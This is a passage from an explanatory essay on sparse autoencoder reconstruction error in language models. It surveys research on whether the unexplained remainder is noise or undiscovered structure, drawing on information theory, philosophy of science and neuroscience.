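However, the test can't rule out curves. Suppose a circular feature adds the vector $(1, \cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ whenever it is present. Its squared length is 2 at every angle, so a probe can compute it by doubling the first coordinate. The weekday circle has a component of this kind, since one of its directions tracks intensity.

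### What linear predictability leaves open

The regression shows that an SAE misses certain subspaces, but not that these subspaces contain interpretable features. In the example with four activations, the remainder would be equally predictable whether the second coordinate recorded something important or held random numbers.

Engels and colleagues therefore add an explicit model, in which the remainder has three sources:

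- features that the SAE has not learned;
- a dense part of the activation that no small set of directions can describe;
- errors that the SAE introduces itself, for example by getting a latent's strength wrong.

They suggest that linear error mostly comes from the unlearned features and the dense part, and nonlinear error mostly from the SAE's own mistakes. To test this, they used one SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, since they knew exactly which latents these contained. They hid some latents, then added random noise either to the activations to imitate a dense part, or to the reconstructions to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added.

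But the method failed on artificial activations made from random directions, even with no noise added. The nonlinear error should then have stayed constant as more directions were hidden, but it rose and fell. The paper's interpretation of the split therefore depends on real activations resembling sums of SAE latents, which is part of the dispute.

They also trained new SAEs on each part of one SAE's remainder, the linear error and the nonlinear error. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for nonlinear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. This supports the idea that the linear error contains more unlearned features, but the differences are small, and both SAEs left more than half the variance unexplained. Both parts of the remainder affected the model's predictions roughly in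 proportion to their size.

Shi and colleagues point out that the often-quoted figure of "about half" for the predictable share is an average of the scores for separate coordinates, which can differ greatly in variance. If a linear map explains 90% of a coordinate with variance 9 and 10% of a coordinate with variance 1, the average score is 50%, but the map explains 82% of the total variance.

### Attempts to shrink the remainder

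An SAE's encoder is so simple that it may activate the wrong latents even when the dictionary contains the right ones. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a good combination of latents for each activation separately. It used no more latents than the original encoder did. Gradient pursuit reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is not the main cause of the nonlinear error. The directions in the dictionary or the limit on active latents could still be responsible.

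SAEs trained on earlier parts of the network contain some of the information that the layer 20 SAE misses. Gemma Scope has separate SAEs for the previous layer's residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. A linear map from one of these SAEs' reconstructions could predict between 6% and 10% of the total error at layer 20, and between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. This could help researchers trace a computation through several layers, but it doesn't improve the layer 20 dictionary, and most of the error remains unexplained.

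Another approach is to train the dictionary on a narrower range of text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text, at every level of sparsity tested. A linear map could also predict less of what they left unexplained.

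We would expect this from Engels and colleagues' account. A dictionary that doesn't need latents for football or French has more room for rare medical features, so it learns more of them and leaves less linear error. O'Neill and colleagues go further and suggest that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features needed for one domain. Their results don't establish this, because low linear error means only that little of the remainder is linearly predictable. Exam questions in a uniform format may also be unusually easy to reconstruct.

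Delisle and Tan found that on tokens with massive activations, ordinary SAEs for three of the models they tested used about 63 of their 64 active latents for features related to the main direction. When they removed this direction from the activations before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the error outside it fell by 34% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by less than 5% for the other models. So massive activations waste some of an SAE's capacity, but they account for little of the unexplained error in most models.

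### Dictionaries in 2026

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) made the most systematic recent measurements in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B after scaling every activation to the same length, which limits the influence of massive activations.

| Latents | Active per token | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 32 | 34.7% |
| 32,000 | 32 | 31.9% |
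| 64,000 | 32 | 29.7% |
| 128,000 | 32 | 28.0% |
| Limit of the fitted formula | 32 | 24.0% |
| 32,000 | about 100 | 23.7% |

Each doubling of the dictionary helped less than the one before. The last row is a different type of SAE that used about three times as many latents per token. With only 32,000 latents, it did slightly better than the formula predicts for an unlimited dictionary with 32 active latents. So at least part of the floor comes from the sparsity limit rather than from a component of the activation that latents can't represent. But if the limit is too loose, a dictionary can use enough latents at once to reconstruct anything without revealing the network's units.

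A shortage of training text doesn't explain the remainder either, since the largest SAE did almost as well when Koriagin and colleagues trained it on 160 million activations, repeated eight times, as when they used 1.28 billion different ones. SAEs with 32,000 latents left 29% to 32% unexplained at three depths of Llama, and 20% to 26% in the middle layers of three Qwen3 models. The estimated limit of 24% is less certain, because it is extrapolated from dictionaries that differ only eightfold in size, with one training run for each setting.

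Still, three separate fits give similar floors: about 19% for Gemma 2 9B, 20% for GPT-4 with 32 active latents and 24% for Llama 3.1 8B. The agreement is only rough, because the fits involve different layers, sparsity limits and ways of scaling the activations. Delisle and Tan also found a remainder of 12% to 33% of the variance outside the main direction with 64 active latents, though their dictionaries were small.

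The newest large public collection is Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and includes SAEs with up to a million latents. Massive activations can distort its scores. Delisle and Tan found that its error outside the main direction was typically about twice the total FVU. For a similar collection for Qwen models, the ratio was nearly 100 until they excluded activations with extreme lengths, which made up fewer than 1% of the total.

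Massive activations can also make an SAE look worse than it is. According to *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction error in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B. Whether such tokens raise or lower an SAE's score depends on how well it reconstructs them.

Some papers use "dark matter" for a different quantity. Shi and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on tracing computations through an 18-layer model, where 39% of the influence on the output passed through the unexplained part. This share weights each path by its effect on the output, so it can't be compared with an FVU of 39%.

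A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is weak evidence that a dictionary has found what a network learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its SAEs explained 80% to 90% of the variance in most parts of the models studied. For Pythia-70m, SAEs explained about the same share whether the model was trained or still had its random starting weights.

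## What can "noise" mean in a deterministic network?

Gao and colleagues suspected that part of the remainder might be unstructured noise. But a language model's weights and input text determine its activations, apart from tiny differences in how hardware rounds sums. A neuron in an animal's brain, by contrast, may respond differently to the same picture on two occasions. Chatbots vary their answers only because a program draws each token at random after the last layer has finished. So "noise" in the activations has to mean something other than chance. It has at least five possible meanings, and each needs its own test.

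### Variation that doesn't affect the answer

Noise can be whatever varies without affecting the answer to a particular question. If a researcher wants to know which weekday a sentence mentions, differences between formal and casual sentences are noise. To test whether a component is noise in this sense, the researcher can replace it with its average over many inputs and check whether the weekday is still readable.

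A component's size is a poor substitute for this test. Olah warned in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a curve's smaller principal components may look like noise but may be essential to its geometry, as with the ripples in Haiku's character-count curve.

### Interference

In work on superposition, noise usually means interference. Two features interfere if the dot product of their directions isn't zero, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive values as the harmful ones. In this case the activation is the exact sum of its features, and the noise appears only when something reads one of them.

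Interference can also help. Prieto and colleagues point out that features that tend to occur together can reinforce each other's readings. Suppose two features always have the same strength $a$, and a network stores both along one direction with arrows of length $1/\sqrt2$. The activation then has length $\sqrt2\,a$, and reading either feature gives exactly $a$, half of which is interference from the other feature.

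Weights can contain interference too. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this a central problem in explaining a whole network rather than its behaviour on one prompt. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) studies the problem in a trained model, where some connections between features are large but make no obvious sense. A summary in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes two measurements. A weight's *effectiveness* estimates how much it affects the function the model computes, and its *helpfulness* is how much removing it would raise the loss. A weight can be effective but harmful, which makes it noise relative to the training objective even though the model's output depends on it.

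### Traces of training

The random starting weights and the arbitrary order of the training text both affect the finished network. We can find these effects by retraining with different starting weights or a different text order and seeing what changes. Comparing the networks requires care because they can store the same information in different directions. For example, chance may determine which direction represents Tuesday, but not whether the network has such a direction.

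In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with made-up aliases so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. Afterwards, the average activations for the six sets lay in training order almost on a straight line in a two-dimensional projection. A linear probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people it had not been trained on.

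The training order was the cause. When the researchers mixed the six sets from the start, the probe did no better than guessing. When they trained on an earlier set again at the end, its average moved to the "most recent" end of the line. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that training doesn't remove the distinction because it doesn't interfere with the task.

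This direction is noise if we want to know when a person was born, but it is the signal if we want to know when the model learned about them. The model can also learn to use this direction, since after further fine-tuning it could name the training stage of new aliases with about 80% accuracy.

### Parts that later layers ignore

A component could also be noise to the network if nothing in later layers depends on it. To test this, researchers replace the component with its average, or with its value from another input, and check whether the network's output changes. Inspecting the weights is not enough. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that lower the network's confidence even though they write to directions that the final matrix maps to nearly zero.

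The remainder is not noise by this test, because Engels and colleagues found that even its nonlinear part affects the model's predictions. But the test's result depends on the inputs and the measure of success. For example, later layers may not use the training-order direction when the model answers questions about birthdays, but may start to use it after fine-tuning.

### Strings without a pattern

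Finally, noise can mean the absence of any pattern that would allow a shorter description. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov defined this precisely for a single fixed string of digits, without using probability. Vereshchagin and Vitányi work out the theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*.

A model of a string $x$ is any set $S$ that contains it. One can describe $x$ by giving a program that lists the members of $S$, followed by the position of $x$ in the list, which takes about $\log_2|S|$ bits. The *structure function* is

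$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_S\left\{\log_2|S| \;:\; x\in S,\ K(S)\le\alpha\right\}$$

where $K(S)$ is the length of the shortest program that lists $S$. It gives the smallest number of bits needed for the position if the program can have at most $\alpha$ bits.

A string of bits can be described by a program that lists possible strings, together with the string's position in that list. Suppose a string has 1,000 bits, where every second bit is 0 and coin flips decided the rest. A very short program can list all strings of 1,000 bits, and the position then takes 1,000 bits. A slightly longer program lists only the strings in which every second bit is 0, which cuts the position to 500 bits. Shortening the position by another bit means writing one of the coin flips into the program, which makes the program about one bit longer, so the total doesn't shrink. Vereshchagin and Vitányi count the information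 in the slightly longer program as meaningful and the other 500 bits as noise. A more detailed program overfits, because the detail it adds is noise.

By this standard, a network's activations contain hardly any noise. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion two-byte weights, or 16 gigabytes. One layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, which take up 8 kilobytes at the same precision. The 1.28 billion activations that Koriagin and colleagues used to train their largest SAE would therefore fill about 10 terabytes. A program of less than 20 gigabytes, containing the weights and the text, could regenerate them all, so at most about 0.2% of the bits could be noise, and none of the bits are noise to someone who already has the weights and the text.

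A short description of data may be wrong about what produced the data. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine 100,000 flips of a fair coin that all come up 0. "All zeros" is by far the best description of the result, even though the coin was fair. Similarly, a dictionary could compress activations very well without identifying the units the network uses.

The theory also offers no practical test, because no algorithm can compute $K$ for every string. We can compute closer and closer upper bounds on the structure function, but we can't know how close they are. We can't even approximate how well the best model fits.

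### Observers with limited time

Kolmogorov's definition allows programs to run for as long as they like. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, adapt the idea to observers with limited computing time. Among the programs that can assign a probability to any possible data $X$ within a time limit $T$, they choose

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

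where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the structure that such an observer can learn. The average number of bits that remain is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is noise to that observer.

Pseudorandom generators show how much the time limit matters. These programs stretch a short key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose one turns a 128-bit key into a million bits. Someone with unlimited time could try every key, so for them the string holds only 128 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to fast programs, the output of such generators has nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, which here would mean close to a million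 bits of noise. The proof assumes that such generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

A time limit can also give an observer more structure to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die by a simple rule. An observer with unlimited time would just apply the rule. An observer with less time does better to learn about "gliders" and other shapes that keep moving across the grid in predictable ways. These shapes are real regularities, even though they aren't part of the rule. Linear features may be similar. Nobody can follow a network's billions of multiplications by hand, but a person who knows which features are active can predict some of what the model will do.

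The distinction between linear and nonlinear error also depends on the observer. Anyone who has the SAE can compute the whole error exactly by subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the activation. Nonlinear error is therefore unpredictable only for an observer restricted to linear maps.

Unlike the structure function, epiplexity can be estimated in practice. One rough method is to train a neural network on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. A large area means the network had a lot to learn. Finzi and colleagues applied their methods to data sets, not activations, but the same procedure could estimate how much structure a network of a given size can still learn from a remainder.

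### Thermometers and planets

Scientists had to separate signal from noise in deterministic processes long before they had neural networks. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes *data*, the individual results that scientists record, from *phenomena*, which theories explain. Lead melts at about 327 °C, but repeated readings from one thermometer differ slightly. Each reading has causes, such as impurities in the lead and when the observer looked. A theory of molecular structure can explain the melting point, but not why one reading was a little high. The scatter is noise relative to that theory, whether or not anything random produced it.

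They argue that phenomena are stable and show up in different kinds of data. For example, in 1973 physicists at CERN found evidence for weak neutral currents, a type of particle interaction, in about 100 of 290,000 photographs of particle tracks. An American team found evidence for them in 8 of about 330 records from electronic detectors. An effect that appears with only one procedure may be an artifact. By this standard, the weekday circle is a good candidate for a phenomenon, because researchers have found it by clustering latents, by fitting probes and by intervening on the model. A latent that appears in only one SAE looks more like data than a phenomenon.

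McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, objects that the data don't determine which patterns are phenomena. Any data set equals a simple pattern plus a difference:

$$F(x) = (a\sin\omega x + b\cos\omega x) + R(x)$$

If we choose a different pattern, $R$ changes to make up the difference, so the same data contain infinitely many patterns, each with its own level of noise. Kepler took the planets' orbits to be ellipses and small departures from them to be noise. Newton explained those departures by the pull of other bodies. McAllister concludes that investigators decide how much noise to accept, and therefore which patterns count as phenomena.

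Researchers make this kind of decision when they choose how many latents an SAE may use at once, because a higher limit leaves less of the variance unexplained.

McAllister goes further in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026) and argues that every pattern in a data set is evidence of some structure in the world, because the world caused all of the data. Noise in one project must then be signal in another. For example, astrophysicists ignored the marks that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere left in their measurements of starlight. A later researcher used the same records to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

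### Are all patterns equal?

Critics reply that some patterns describe data much better than others. Describing a set of thermometer readings as "about 327 degrees, plus small deviations" takes less space than listing the readings. They could also be described as a list of telephone numbers plus a difference, but the difference would have to contain all the telephone numbers again, with the opposite sign, to cancel them out. That description would be longer than the readings themselves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed two signs that a pattern is real: it shortens the description of the data, and it helps to predict new data.

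McAllister rejects both. He argues that when a pattern fits new data badly, we learn only that it comes with more noise than we thought, and that any limit on acceptable noise is arbitrary. He also argues that which pattern gives the shortest description depends on everything else that affects the data, so an experimenter could change the other causes until a pattern that nothing had caused gave the shortest description. This second argument seems weak, because the experimenter could make the telephone numbers a good description of the readings only by introducing causes that produce those numbers, and the pattern would then have a cause.

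McAllister is right that investigators choose the question, but they don't choose the answer. This is especially clear in a neural network, because researchers can remove a pattern from an activation and rerun the rest of the computation to see what changes. Astronomers can't do that with the ellipse in the orbit of Mars. The weights and the input cause every component of an activation, so researchers can distinguish components by their effect on a particular output, but not by whether they have a cause.

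To call the remainder noise, we therefore have to specify an observer and a task. For example, we could claim that a linear map can't predict most of a given SAE's remainder from the activation. This is true of some SAEs and false of others. We could also claim that later layers predict the next token just as well without the remainder, but the results of Engels and colleagues contradict this.

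## Is the remainder noise or structure that nobody has found?

When researchers replace a model's activations with SAE reconstructions, its predictions get worse, so later layers must depend on the remainder in some way. An unfair comparison explains most of why, in 2024, losing the remainder seemed to hurt a model several times more than its size would suggest. It is harder to find out what the remainder consists of, because several of the possible explanations predict the same results. The remainder could be features too rare for the SAE to learn, signals too common for a sparse code, badly fitted curves, the SAE's own mistakes, or something with no structure at all.

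### Do SAE errors do unusual damage?

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, one layer at a time, and measured the KL divergence, which is zero if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. For comparison, Gurnee also moved each original activation the same distance in a random direction. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random changes.

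Two simple explanations for the gap failed. Reconstructions are usually shorter than the original activations, but shortening the originals to match had almost no effect. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, so errors building up over a text don't explain it.

Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and may miss important parts of what a model represents, but also suspected that random directions were a poor comparison. For a small change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the activation,

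$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top F\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

where the matrix $F$ records how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Suppose the model ignores half of its dimensions and is equally sensitive to the others. A random change then wastes half of its squared length on dimensions that don't matter, while a change confined to the useful half does twice as much damage. If only 22% of the dimensions mattered, the ratio would be 4.5. So errors could produce the whole gap just by lying where activations normally vary.

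One commenter saw the gap as good news for SAEs, because an SAE that had learned the right directions but got the strengths wrong would make errors more damaging than random changes of the same size. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random change of length 10 typically alters the reading along any given direction by about 0.4, which the network may be able to suppress as interference, but a change of that length along one feature's direction alters that feature's reading by 10. Gurnee replied that the damage should then be consistently high, whereas many reconstructions did no more harm than random changes and others did far more.

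Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for this kind of noise suppression. They found a plateau around real activations, which they could turn by about 40 degrees in a random direction before the model's predictions changed much. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance had no such plateau. Moving a real activation towards another real one changed the predictions sooner than moving it towards an artificial one. Moving it in directions chosen without regard to the covariance, like Gurnee's, had a much weaker effect than either.

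This comparison was also flawed, because moving from $\mathbf{x}$ towards $\mathbf{x}'$ means adding a multiple of $\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}$, which turns down every active feature. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead added a multiple of $\mathbf{x}_1-\mathbf{x}_2$, the difference between two unrelated activations. Against this baseline, SAE errors no longer looked unusual. At layer 6 they did nearly the same damage, though the match varied considerably between layers. Whether $\mathbf{x}_1$ and $\mathbf{x}_2$ were real or artificial made little difference. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its results on sensitive directions.

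So there is no longer much reason to think that SAEs miss something especially important. But if the linear representation hypothesis is true, the new baseline, the difference between two real activations, is itself a mixture of real features. Losing the remainder then hurts GPT-2 about as much as adding a random mixture of its own features. The result also doesn't favour noise over structure, because artificial vectors that share only the covariance of real activations do similar damage.

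### Damage in proportion to size

Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost predictive accuracy returned. Each error restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have restored slightly more than that.

These are averages, so a small part of the remainder could still account for most of the damage. Shi and colleagues review cases in which a component's variance doesn't match its effect on the model's output. In one, the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents for it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. In another, researchers split concept vectors into two parts. They chose the first for its effect on the model's output, and it held only 6% to 7% of the variance.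 Swapping that part between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

Removing a component that is always there could also make predictions worse even if it carries no information about the input, because later layers may have adapted to its presence.

In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) listed possible sources of SAE error: poor training, too few active latents, dense signals and mistaken assumptions about activations. Later work has tested most of these, though rarely one at a time.

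### Features too rare to learn

Olah's example of San Francisco's coffee shops, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, also gives a rough estimate of how many features an SAE misses. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. The SAE also had no feature for Olah, although Claude can say who he is. Memorised passages of text might add many more features. Rare features like these could be the vast majority, and researchers may never find most of them without much more efficient methods.

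An obvious objection is that features this rare should contribute hardly any variance. A feature with strength $a$ that is present on a small share $p$ of tokens contributes only about $pa^2$. But there may be a great many of them. If all features are equally strong, don't interfere, and have frequencies that fall as $i^{-s}$, the share of variance missed by a dictionary of the $N$ most common features is

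$$\frac{\sum_{i>N} i^{-s}}{\sum_{i\ge 1} i^{-s}}$$

With $s = 1.5$, a dictionary of 128,000 latents would leave only 0.2% of the variance unexplained. With $s = 1.1$, it would leave 29%, and a dictionary of 16,000 latents would leave 36%. Koriagin and colleagues measured similar values in Llama 3.1 8B, 28.0% and 34.7%. The match shows that rare features could account for a remainder this large, but it isn't evidence for them, because the exponent of 1.1 was chosen to fit.

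If this explanation is right, dictionaries should improve when they have more latents or less to cover. The linear error shrinks in larger dictionaries, and O'Neill and colleagues reduced it by training on medical text alone. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes when even an optimal SAE can leave a feature in the remainder. This can happen when the feature varies widely while each of the SAE's latents is off, and a stronger sparsity penalty makes such omissions easier. SAEs trained on web text violated the paper's conditions when run on code, at several dictionary sizes. Their remainders on code therefore seem to contain patterns that a dictionary suited to code would have learned.

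Rare features are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Koriagin and colleagues got a much better reconstruction from a different type of SAE that had no more latents but used about three times as many per token. Missing features alone would not explain such a large improvement. They also would not easily explain why the nonlinear error stayed nearly constant in Gemma's middle layers as dictionaries grew.

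### Signals that are almost always present

A sparse code suits features that are usually absent, but a model needs some information at every token. Gurnee points out that GPT-2 small's position embeddings span about 20 dimensions, so an SAE may need 20 active latents to represent a token's position accurately. If the SAE is limited to 32 active latents, that leaves 12 for everything else.

If dense signals like this make up much of the remainder, raising the limit on active latents should shrink it more than adding latents to the dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues' results fit this prediction, but they are also consistent with a typical token having more ordinary sparse features than the limit allows, perhaps 60 or 100.

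In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that dense signals exist. They studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were accidents of training. When they removed the subspace of these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned virtually no dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents had no comparable effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the network's activations.

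Many dense latents have recognisable functions. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, and others promote words that begin with a particular letter. One pair regulates the model's confidence through normalization, like the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues described. Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so it takes two latents to represent a signal that varies in both directions along a line.

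These signals aren't direct evidence about the remainder, because the SAEs had already learned them, but they make it plausible that the remainder contains weaker dense signals that are also useful to the model. A dense signal confined to its own subspace would appear as linear error, which could explain why Engels and colleagues' fits leave some linear error even in very large dictionaries. Such a signal would contradict the claim that few features are active at once, but it could still be a sum of fixed directions.

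Some dense latents are harder to reconcile with the idea that each direction has a fixed meaning. One pair of opposite latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judge answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The directions may track whatever topic is current in a text, although a very abstract fixed meaning is hard to rule out.

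### Curves with too few latents

Suppose ten latents tile a circle, and the SAE uses only the nearest one for each point. Even if the SAE gives that latent the best possible strength, it misses 3.2% of the circle's variance. The error changes direction each time the point passes a latent, so the best linear map from the activation can predict only about 3% of the error. Badly tiled curves would therefore produce error that is almost entirely nonlinear.

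But that error should shrink quickly as dictionaries grow. With 20 latents on the circle instead of 10, it falls to about a quarter. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that approximating a curve closely may take more latents, but curvature alone doesn't stop the error from approaching zero.

The roughly constant nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers therefore suggests that curves are not its main source, unless larger dictionaries use their extra latents for other features. That may be the case, since dictionaries of different sizes divided Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count in much the same places. Researchers could test this on curves they have already mapped, such as those for years or character counts, by measuring how much of the remainder lies in each curve's subspace as the dictionary grows.

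### Wrong strengths or wrong directions

An SAE can also have the right features in its dictionary but measure their strengths badly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example with three features whose true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two interfere with each other, so the SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It misses the third feature and makes the first look strongest, when the second is.

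If mistakes like this caused most of the remainder, a better search through the same dictionary should remove it. Engels and colleagues tried one such search, gradient pursuit, and it barely helped. Even a better reconstruction wouldn't have proved that the search had found the right features. In simulations that Shi and colleagues review, stronger encoders reconstructed activations well by using overlaps between the true directions, without recovering those directions.

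Gradient pursuit can't help if the dictionary is wrong. Shi and colleagues also describe a simulation by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who built activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true directions.

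The first two types left a third of the variance unexplained even though every feature was a single direction and the dictionary had room for all of them. So a remainder of that size in a language model is not by itself evidence against linear features. But random directions are a crude stand-in for a real model's features, which are related to one another and differ greatly in frequency.

### By-products of combining features

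Engels and colleagues suggest that nonlinear error may contain nonlinear functions of linear features. For example, the meaning of "surprise" depends on whether it appears next to "birthday" or "diagnosis", and a network might store the result of combining the two words as well as each word. If so, the strengths of the SAE's latents should help predict the remainder.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) used a model to predict the remainder from the latents in OpenLLaMA-3B, which cut the SAE's error by 23%. The model combined a weighted sum of the latents' strengths with terms for their interactions, and the weighted sum supplied 95.5% of the correction. Claflin argues that networks store how features combine as well as which ones are present.

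The weighted sum is weak evidence for this. An SAE's reconstruction is already a weighted sum of its latents, so if the correction $V\mathbf{f}$ uses the same latents,

$$W_d\,\mathbf{f} + V\mathbf{f} = (W_d+V)\,\mathbf{f}$$

and it only changes the decoder. Claflin had trained the SAE with 1,024 active latents and then kept the strongest 250 for this comparison, so a decoder adjusted to the smaller number would be expected to do better. The interaction terms account for only about 1% of the original error. One latent derived from them did affect formal and emotional words in combination ($p = 0.027$), but Claflin had picked it out of 7,500 for its strong response to those conditions.

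Claflin's correction also reduced the KL gap from 2.99 to 2.1 times the damage of a random change, but the comparison used Gurnee's random directions, so it isn't clear how much of the original gap needed explaining. Training a second SAE directly on the remainder did not significantly improve reconstruction.

### What training on the remainder can show

Engels and colleagues learned a little more by training SAEs on the remainder. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, slightly more than the SAE trained on linear error, and a language model's descriptions of its latents were slightly worse at predicting when those latents would be active.

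We would expect roughly this result if the nonlinear error were noise, but also if it had structure of a kind that SAEs handle badly. Noise has no recurring directions to learn, so a dictionary's latents would fit accidental patterns that are hard to describe. Sparse sums of directions represent curves, dense signals and products of features inefficiently, so the latents would capture only fragments of them. A direction whose meaning changes from text to text would also score badly, because no single description would fit all its examples.

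The result counts against the idea that nonlinear error consists mainly of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture, but only modestly, since the linear error was almost as hard to reconstruct.

A useful control would be a third SAE trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the nonlinear error. If it also left about 59% unexplained, SAEs would have captured nothing in the nonlinear error beyond its covariance. If it left clearly more unexplained, the nonlinear error must contain further structure. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with dictionaries of planes or curves instead of single directions, to see whether those capture more.

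Swapping remainders between prompts would test more directly whether they carry information. Researchers could choose two prompts that differ only in, say, the year they mention, then replace the first prompt's remainder with the second's and leave the first's reconstruction unchanged. If the remainder is noise, the swap might make the model's answer worse, but it shouldn't reliably move the answer towards the second year. If the answer did move that way, researchers could look for the directions responsible and check whether they belong to a known curve.

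To separate rare features from dense signals, researchers need to vary the dictionary size and the number of active latents independently, while keeping the same type of SAE, and compare the errors token by token. Learning a moderately rare feature should remove a large error from the few tokens where it occurs, while making room for a dense signal should remove a small error from nearly all tokens. Extremely rare features are harder to test for. If each token contains several features that occur almost nowhere else, no dictionary of practical size will learn them, and their combined effect will look very much like noise.

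## What did neuroscience learn from the same dispute?

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether the brain's units are single neurons or patterns of activity across many neurons. They have also had to decide whether unexplained variation was noise. There is strong evidence from the brain's navigation system that patterns across neurons matter in their own right. Much of the supposed noise in mouse cortex turned out to follow the animals' movements. But a dispute about motor cortex shows how hard it is to infer a mechanism from a shape in the data.

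### Single neurons and populations

Neuroscientists have traditionally recorded one neuron while something in the world changes. They plot the neuron's firing rate against, say, the direction an animal is facing, and call the result the neuron's tuning curve. In 1972, Horace Barlow built a theory on this approach, called the neuron doctrine. He proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word, and that the brain represents a scene with as few active neurons as possible. The linear representation hypothesis keeps most of this theory but replaces the neuron with a direction in the network's activation space.

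On the population view, the unit is the pattern across a group of neurons. The firing rates of $N$ neurons at one moment form a point in $N$-dimensional space, much like an activation vector. If the group mainly represents one angle, the points from different moments should lie on a ring, whatever the individual tuning curves look like.

Both views often fit the same recordings. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Suppose ten of them cover a one-metre track, with their peaks 10 centimetres apart. When the animal is at 35 centimetres, the cells that peak at 30 and 40 fire equally and the others fire much less. We can describe this activity as two of ten detectors being active, or as one position on a curve. We can describe the character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same two ways.

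As with those latents, researchers need to test whether the ten cells can fire in combinations that lie off the curve. They can't do this by watching the animal walk along the track, because the animal is only ever in one place at a time. They need a situation in which the outside world doesn't constrain which cells fire together.

### A ring for head direction

In 2019, neuroscientists analysed recordings of head-direction cells from the thalamus of seven mice, which had looked for food in an open space and then slept. The sessions good enough for detailed analysis had only 9 to 50 neurons each.

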